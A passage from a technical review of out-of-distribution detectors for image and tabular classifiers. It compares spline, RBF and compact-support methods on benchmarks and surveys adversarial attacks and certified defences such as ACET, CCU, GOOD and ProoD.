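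The detectors rank differently by FPR@95. Averaged over the six novel datasets, it was 25.8% for the spline detector and 22.5% for NAC on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was 57.6% for the spline detector, 50.6% for NAC and 57.4% for softmax confidence, the oldest baseline. The spline detector was therefore no better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, despite having one of the best AUROCs. FPR@95 is more relevant than AUROC for an operator who needs to catch nearly all novel inputs.

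Even when all methods are tested on the same classifiers, the spline detector and NAC use several layers of the network, while softmax confidence and GEN use only its output. Earlier layers retain more information about style, which probably helps detect far images. Part of the spline detector's advantage over GEN may therefore come from the additional layers it uses.

Canevaro and colleagues also tuned the number of grid intervals and clusters separately for each benchmark, using validation data as OpenOOD's rules allow. Such tuning can also greatly affect the competing methods' results. NAC's overall AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.4% in the main comparison to 87.1% when they gave it the full training set, because it works best with about 2% of the images.

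The spline detector is also slow, taking 2.2 milliseconds per image compared with 0.7 for NAC and 0.2 for nearest neighbours. Canevaro and colleagues expect faster implementations because, in other work, replacing the splines with Gaussian radial functions made such networks about three times as fast.

### Full-spectrum tests on ImageNet

The spline detector's strongest result is on the full-spectrum track, where its overall AUROC was 71.5% on ImageNet-200, more than four points above the next best detector, and 78.5% on ImageNet-1K, more than two points above. ASH, the activation-shaping method that removes weak activations, was the runner-up on ImageNet-200 and nearly tied with NAC on ImageNet-1K.

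| Detector | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 54.4% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 72.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 49.3% | 71.8% | 51.8% | 76.0% |
| NAC | 49.6% | 67.0% | 59.5% | 87.5% |
| ASH | 54.7% | 75.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spline networks | 59.7% | 79.3% | 62.7% | 89.1% |

All the near scores are low. On ImageNet-200, the nearest-neighbour detector and NAC did slightly worse than guessing. They tended to rate a drawing or a corrupted photograph of a known class as more novel than a clean photograph of an unknown one. On the ordinary ImageNet-1K track, the best published post-hoc detectors reach 78.2% on near images and 95.7% on far ones. When the familiar data included harmless changes, the best scores in Canevaro and colleagues' comparison were 62.7% and 89.1%.

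It isn't clear why the spline detector holds up better. It takes the median over many features, so a change of style that disturbs only some of them may leave the score unchanged. The advantage would then come more from the scoring rule than from the splines. Canevaro and colleagues didn't repeat their histogram comparison on this track, and Moody and Usevitch tested only on CIFAR.

As on CIFAR-100, the spline detector's advantage disappears at a strict threshold. On full-spectrum ImageNet-200, its average FPR@95 was 78.9%, compared with 77.9% for softmax confidence and 75.0% for ViM, a detector that combines features and logits. The spline detector's FPR@95 on near images was 91.0%. None of these detectors could catch nearly all images from new classes without also flagging most of the familiar images.

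### Hospital records

Canevaro and colleagues also tested the detector on eICU, a database of intensive-care patients in several US hospitals, using features from a transformer for tabular data. In two tests, they split the patients by ethnicity or age, treated one group as familiar, and removed the column that defined the split. In a third, they multiplied one measurement of a familiar patient by 10, 100 or 1,000, and repeated this for 100 choices of measurement. The table compares the spline detector with three distance-based or combined scores.

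| Novel records | Spline networks | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ethnic groups | 61.4% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |
| Patients aged 70 or under | 50.5% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| One value × 10 | 64.6% | 59.9% | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| One value × 100 | 83.0% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| One value × 1,000 | 89.8% | 87.5% | 86.5% | 88.3% |

On the age split, every detector scored between 48% and 51%, which is no better than guessing. Two detectors scored slightly higher than the spline detector. The differences are too small to be meaningful, but they don't support the claim in Canevaro and colleagues' introduction that the spline detector beats the best existing methods on all seven of their benchmarks. Without the age column, the records of a 68-year-old and a 72-year-old may be practically interchangeable, in which case no detector could tell them apart.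 It also isn't obvious that a detector should flag the younger patient.

The multiplied measurements are a better test of extrapolation. The spline detector had the highest AUROC at every factor, so the median apparently didn't hide the strange value here. At a factor of 1,000, however, its FPR@95 was 33.7%, worse than the 28.0% for the Mahalanobis score and 26.6% for ViM.

In their regression tests without a feature extractor, Canevaro and colleagues compared the spline detector only with nearest neighbours, and its AUROC was about two to three points higher. These AUROCs are hard to interpret because inputs needn't be unusual when the target value is.

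### Against the strongest recent detectors

The strongest recent results on ImageNet come from detectors that use ordinary networks, and few of the published figures can be compared directly with those for local networks. For example, *Catalyst* reached an FPR@95 of 17.0% with ReAct on the ordinary track with far images. Canevaro and colleagues' ImageNet results are for the full-spectrum track, where the familiar images are much harder to accept, so the difference between the two doesn't show which detector is better.

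Simple distance measures already beat the stacked RBF layers on DINOv2 features, and Müller and Hein's rescaling of feature vectors has improved the Mahalanobis score further. Their method needs no retraining and works with almost any network, whereas a compact support or RBF layer has to be trained for each new set of classes.

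## Inputs built to look familiar, and provable bounds on confidence

The benchmarks so far test detectors on novel images, such as photographs of house numbers, that were not selected to fool a particular detector. An attacker starts with a novel image and alters it until the detector accepts it as familiar, usually changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A detector can distinguish ordinary novel images from familiar ones almost perfectly and still accept nearly all of the altered novel images.

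### Why a local output layer doesn't stop an attacker

A local neuron activates only for features in a limited region, but the layers that compute those features aren't local, so they don't confine which images can produce them. An attacker needs only one image whose features fall inside an active region.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how small changes to many pixels add up in such layers. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of n pixels whose weights have an average size of m. Changing every pixel by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the feature by εmn. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the feature rises by 3.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only 0.14. If a novel image's feature lies 3 units outside a compact support neuron's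 ball, an attacker can therefore move it inside by changing each pixel by 0.1, while camera noise of that size will almost never do so.

Activations that are exactly zero can make a network look more robust to attack than it is. Most attacks follow the gradient of the detection score, which is zero when every local neuron is inactive, so the search doesn't move. An attacker can get around this by picking a familiar image and changing the novel image to bring its features closer to the familiar one's. The distance between the two sets of features still has a nonzero gradient when the local neurons are inactive.

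In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) ran into the same problem with networks trained to give a flat response to novel images. Their attacks often got stuck, so they also started them from images with increased contrast and from images that had fooled other networks. Without these extra starting points, they would have mistaken some weak defences for strong ones.

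### The early case for RBF neurons

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks to networks being too linear, and they expected RBF networks to resist them. Their attack takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss for the correct class, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The table shows results on MNIST with ε = 0.25. The last column is the share of random noise images that the network classified as some digit with more than 50% confidence. Each neuron in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

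| Network | Error on attacked digits | Average confidence on attacked digits | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| RBF, no hidden layer | 55.4% | 1.2% (errors only) | 0% |

The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but its confidence in the wrong answers was very low. On ordinary digits its confidence averaged 60.6%, so a confidence threshold could reject most of the errors.

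This is weaker evidence about novelty detection than it seems. The attack moves a digit away from its correct class without aiming at any other class, so an RBF network naturally gives low confidence. Someone trying to pass a detector would move the input towards a centre. This is difficult when the neurons measure distance in pixel space, because ε = 0.25 lets an image move at most 0.25 × √784 = 7 units. When they measure distance in feature space, the feature extractor can turn the same small change into a much larger one.

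The resistance came with lower accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues say RBF neurons can't generalise well because they aren't invariant to any significant transformation, such as a shift of the digit. They also tried deeper RBF networks, but every model local enough to resist the attack had a high training error.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues later used RBF neurons only in the output layer. They report that a rejection threshold made these networks resistant to several attacks, with a small loss of classification accuracy. Relatively few of the altered images that fooled an ordinary convolutional network also fooled theirs, and vice versa. This helps only if the attacker has no copy of the network and has to develop the images on a different one.

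### Training against the worst nearby noise

Hein and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU network and changed its training. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) minimises

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of max over u of log(maxₖ pₖ(u))

The first average is over the familiar images x with their correct classes y. The second is over noise images z, and for each z it takes the maximum over all images u that differ from z by at most ε in each pixel. This term is smallest when all classes have equal probability at every such u. The experiments used λ = 1 and ε = 0.3.

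Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were uniform random noise. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds, so that neighbouring pixels had similar values, and then stretched the contrast to the full range.

Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. Each of 40 steps changes the pixels by 0.0075 in the direction that raises the network's confidence, and any value outside the allowed range is moved back to the nearest edge of that range. The 40 steps are just enough for a pixel to reach the limit of 0.3. Testing uses 200 steps.

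The table shows average confidence on noise before and after this search. "Noise only" is training on the same noise without the search.

| Familiar images | Noise: plain | Noise: ACET | Attacked noise: plain | Attacked noise: noise only | Attacked noise: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| House numbers | 72.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
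| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

Training on noise alone was enough to keep confidence low on ordinary noise, but it barely helped against the attack except on digits. ACET kept confidence close to an even split between classes in both cases. ACET's benefit carried over only partly to real images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs.

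ACET's protection also depends on what the attacker may change. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, trained ACET on uniform noise with the same limit of 0.3 per pixel, then searched much larger regions of a different shape. The search raised the network's confidence above its median for familiar photographs on 64.5% of the noise images for CIFAR-10 and 96.5% for CIFAR-100. For versions of ACET trained on a large collection of web photographs, the shares were 0% and 3.5%.

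ACET's results on altered photographs are inconsistent. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, an attack with ε = 0.01 lowered its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers only from 96.6% to 88.0%. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021), Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein retrained ACET with a different architecture and different web photographs, and used a broader set of attacks. At the same ε, AUROC fell from 99.3% to 4.6%. They found that ACET training sometimes produces almost no robustness.

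### A model car and black lines on the track

Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a local output layer against a physical attack. DAVE-II, a convolutional network from Nvidia, steered their one-tenth-scale model car from camera images. They divided the steering range of −30 to 30 degrees into ten classes and replaced the network's fully connected layers with one RBF neuron per class. They trained the network with the loss that Habib Zadeh and colleagues had proposed.

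The network also computes a probability that the image belongs to no class:

P(reject) = 1 / Πₖ (1 + exp(λ − φₖ))

φₖ is the squared distance from the image's features to the centre of class k, and λ is a constant. The car stopped when this probability reached 0.6. If only one centre is anywhere near the features, that happens when its squared distance exceeds λ + 0.4, so the rule is close to a plain distance threshold.

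Burruss and colleagues laid black lines across the track, using a method other researchers had designed to mislead steering networks. Each network drove 12 trial runs.

| Outcome | Ordinary DAVE-II | With RBF output |
|---|---|---|
| Left the lane | 8 | 2 |
| Completed the section | 4 | 3 |
| Stopped safely | – | 7 |

The RBF version didn't complete more runs, so its benefit came from stopping. It detected 90.8% of 1,028 camera images with black lines, and 96.4% of its alarms were correct. A separate autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs badly, detected 90%, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. The RBF network took 44 milliseconds per image to steer and detect, compared with 118 for the ordinary steering network and the autoencoder combined.

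In a second experiment, Burruss and colleagues tampered with the training data. They added a yellow sticky note to some photographs of traffic signs and labelled them as 80 km/h signs, so that the trained network would give that label to other signs with a note. When 35% of the training data carried the note, the attack worked about 90% of the time on an ordinary network and almost never on one with an RBF output. When more than 70% carried it, the attack worked on both.

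The attacker did not target the RBF layer in either experiment. The black lines were meant to mislead steering, not to place the image's features near a class centre. The layer detected a disturbance designed for other networks, but the results don't show how well it would detect lines optimised against its rejection score.

### Certified certain uncertainty

Meinke and Hein avoid the weakness of the feature extractor by measuring distance between images. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), fits one mixture of Gaussians to the familiar images and another to a broad collection of unrelated ones. Each mixture has 100 centres. With p_in and p_out for the two densities, and c(y|x) for an ordinary classifier's softmax probability, the probability of class y is

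p(y|x) = [c(y|x) p_in(x) + (λ/K) p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

K is the number of classes, and λ is the assumed ratio of novel to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. The result is a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and an even split across the K classes, so the most probable class never changes.

The bound depends on the ratio ρ = p_in(x)/p_out(x). For simplicity, suppose each mixture is a single Gaussian in D dimensions. The two Gaussians have the same centre, with width σ for familiar images and θ > σ for unrelated ones. Let d be the distance from x to the centre.

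1. Since c(y|x) is at most 1, p(y|x) ≤ (1/K)(1 + Kρ/λ)/(1 + ρ/λ).
2. The right-hand side is at most (1/K)(1 + (K − 1)ρ/λ), so confidence approaches an even split as ρ approaches zero.
3. For the two Gaussians, ρ = (θ/σ)ᴰ exp(−d²(1/σ² − 1/θ²)/2). The exponent is negative because θ is larger than σ, so ρ vanishes with distance.
4. Confidence is therefore at most (1 + ε)/K, where ε is now a small tolerance, once

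d² ≥ 2[D log(θ/σ) + log((K − 1)/(λε))] / (1/σ² − 1/θ²)

With several centres, the distances between them add further terms. The last term of the published theorem is too small by a factor of √2. This error affects the distance but not the conclusion that confidence falls to an even split across the classes.

With D = 784, ten classes, λ = 1, σ = 1, θ = 2 and ε = 0.1, confidence is guaranteed to be at most 11% from d = 38.2 outwards. A typical familiar input lies √784 = 28 from the centre, so the guarantee starts about 36% further out. The bound changes abruptly and is still 99% at d = 37.9. For a novel image at a distance of 30, the bound is practically 100%, so the classifier may be as overconfident as before.

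The same formula gives a bound for a ball of radius R around an input if every familiar centre is treated as R closer and every unrelated centre as R further away. In the example, an input at a distance of 60 gets a certified radius of 11.3, while the true radius is 21.8. The certified radius is smaller because the bound allows for a point that is closer to one Gaussian's centre and further from the other's, which is impossible here because the two centres coincide.

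Meinke and Hein certified such balls around 200 images of uniform noise and searched each ball for the input with the highest confidence. Before the search, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network separated uniform noise from photographs with an AUROC of 96.8%, and outlier exposure reached 98.8%. After the search, both scored 0.0%, while CCU stayed at 100%. CCU's classification error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network, though the gap was larger on CIFAR-100, at 25.9% compared with 23.3%. CCU also gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, so some familiar images also receive near-even predictions.

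CCU scales distances by how much the familiar images vary in each direction, so its balls poorly fit attacks that limit the change per pixel. For a CIFAR image, an unscaled ball needs a radius of ε√3072, or about 55ε, to contain every image within ε per pixel, and the scaling increases it further. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the resulting bounds were useless even for uniform noise. They also say that CCU gives no meaningful guarantee for pairs of similar datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

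### Bounds for small changes: GOOD and ProoD

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), computes an upper limit on the network's confidence for all images within ε per pixel of a given one. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for each value through the network instead of a single number. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The weighted sum lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the output lies between 0 and 0.4. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the gap between any two logits, and therefore on the confidence.

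GOOD trains the network to lower this limit on confidence for a large collection of web photographs. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way is guaranteed to stay at or below 22.7%, even if every pixel changes by up to 0.01. But the intervals widen with each layer, which restricts GOOD to fairly shallow and less accurate networks.

ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues' 2021 paper, computes the intervals only for a small separate network that estimates the probability s(x) that an input is familiar. A classifier of any design supplies c(y|x), and the final probability is

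p(y|x) = s(x) c(y|x) + (1 − s(x))/K

Since c(y|x) is at most 1, confidence is at most s(x) + (1 − s(x))/K. If the intervals show that s stays below 0.2 for every allowed change, a ten-class network's confidence stays below 28%, even if the attacker drives c(y|x) to 1.

ProoD also has low confidence far from the data, without any local neurons. The small network's last hidden layer outputs ReLU values, which can't be negative, and training keeps all the weights applied to them negative. Far along a ray from the origin, at least one of these values keeps growing unless all of them stay fixed. If one grows, the logit of s falls without limit and confidence tends to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found no ray on which all the values stayed fixed.

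The table shows AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers with ε = 0.01. "Attacked" uses the highest confidence the attacks found for each novel image, and "guaranteed" uses the proven upper limit.

| Method | Accuracy | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
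| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD guarantees an AUROC of 53.3% even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every novel image. Guessing would normally score about the same, but undefended networks fall to almost zero under this attack. The guarantee barely reduces accuracy. It is much weaker on CIFAR-100, at 19.7% with house numbers as the novel images, and stronger on larger photographs of animals, at 67.4% with aircraft.

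No method gives a useful guarantee on how many altered novel images will pass when the detector is set to accept 95% of familiar images (FPR@95). GOOD and ProoD also need suitable examples of novel images for training, and neither protects against attacks that alter familiar images so that the detector rejects them.

### Attacks in both directions

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, consider both alterations that raise a novel image's score and alterations that lower a familiar one's. They found that ODIN and a newer detector, PRO, which both alter the input before scoring it, each resist one kind of alteration but are vulnerable to the other.

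Their detector, ROSS, adds random noise to an image many times and applies an existing score, such as GEN with its sign reversed, to each copy. It takes the median score M and the typical deviation from it, V. With S as the value that 95% of familiar images exceed, the final score is

min(S, M) + max(0, M − S) · (1 + λ/V)

For S = 0.5, M = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, a stable image with V = 0.05 scores 1.4, while an unstable one with V = 0.5 scores 0.86. The bonus applies only above S, because some far OOD images have stable but low scores.

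Stoica and colleagues report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack. Adding more noise improves resistance but makes detection worse on unaltered images. They tested this resistance with attacks but did not prove it, and an attacker who averages over noisy copies during the search might do better. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead retrains the network on attacked images, and reports that training against one kind of attack also helped against others.

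### Comparing the guarantees

The table sets these bounds beside the earlier results for RBF, compact support and squared extra-class networks.

| Method | Space | Where it holds | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF layer with softmax, no biases | Inputs to the layer | Beyond a distance set mainly by the neurons' width | Any input with features that far from every centre |
| Compact support layer | Inputs to the layer | Outside every ball | Any input with features there; the output is exactly zero |
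| Squared extra class | Inputs to the whole network | In the limit, at no stated distance | Almost every direction from the origin |
| CCU | Pixels, scaled by their variation | Beyond a computable distance, and in balls around distant inputs | Noise and other very distant images |
| GOOD | Pixels | Within ε per pixel of a given image | Images whose computed limit is low, including some near OOD ones |
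| ProoD | Pixels | Within ε per pixel of a given image; also in the limit, at no stated distance | As for GOOD; also rays on which the small network's last hidden values grow |

Interval bounds could in principle extend the compact support guarantee from features to images. If a feature provably stays between 2.1 and 2.9 for every allowed change to an image, a neuron that is active only between 0 and 2 outputs exactly zero for all the changed images. But ProoD's small network has only five layers, not counting pooling. The extractors under most local output layers have many more, so the intervals could become too wide to prove that the neurons output zero for every allowed change to any image.
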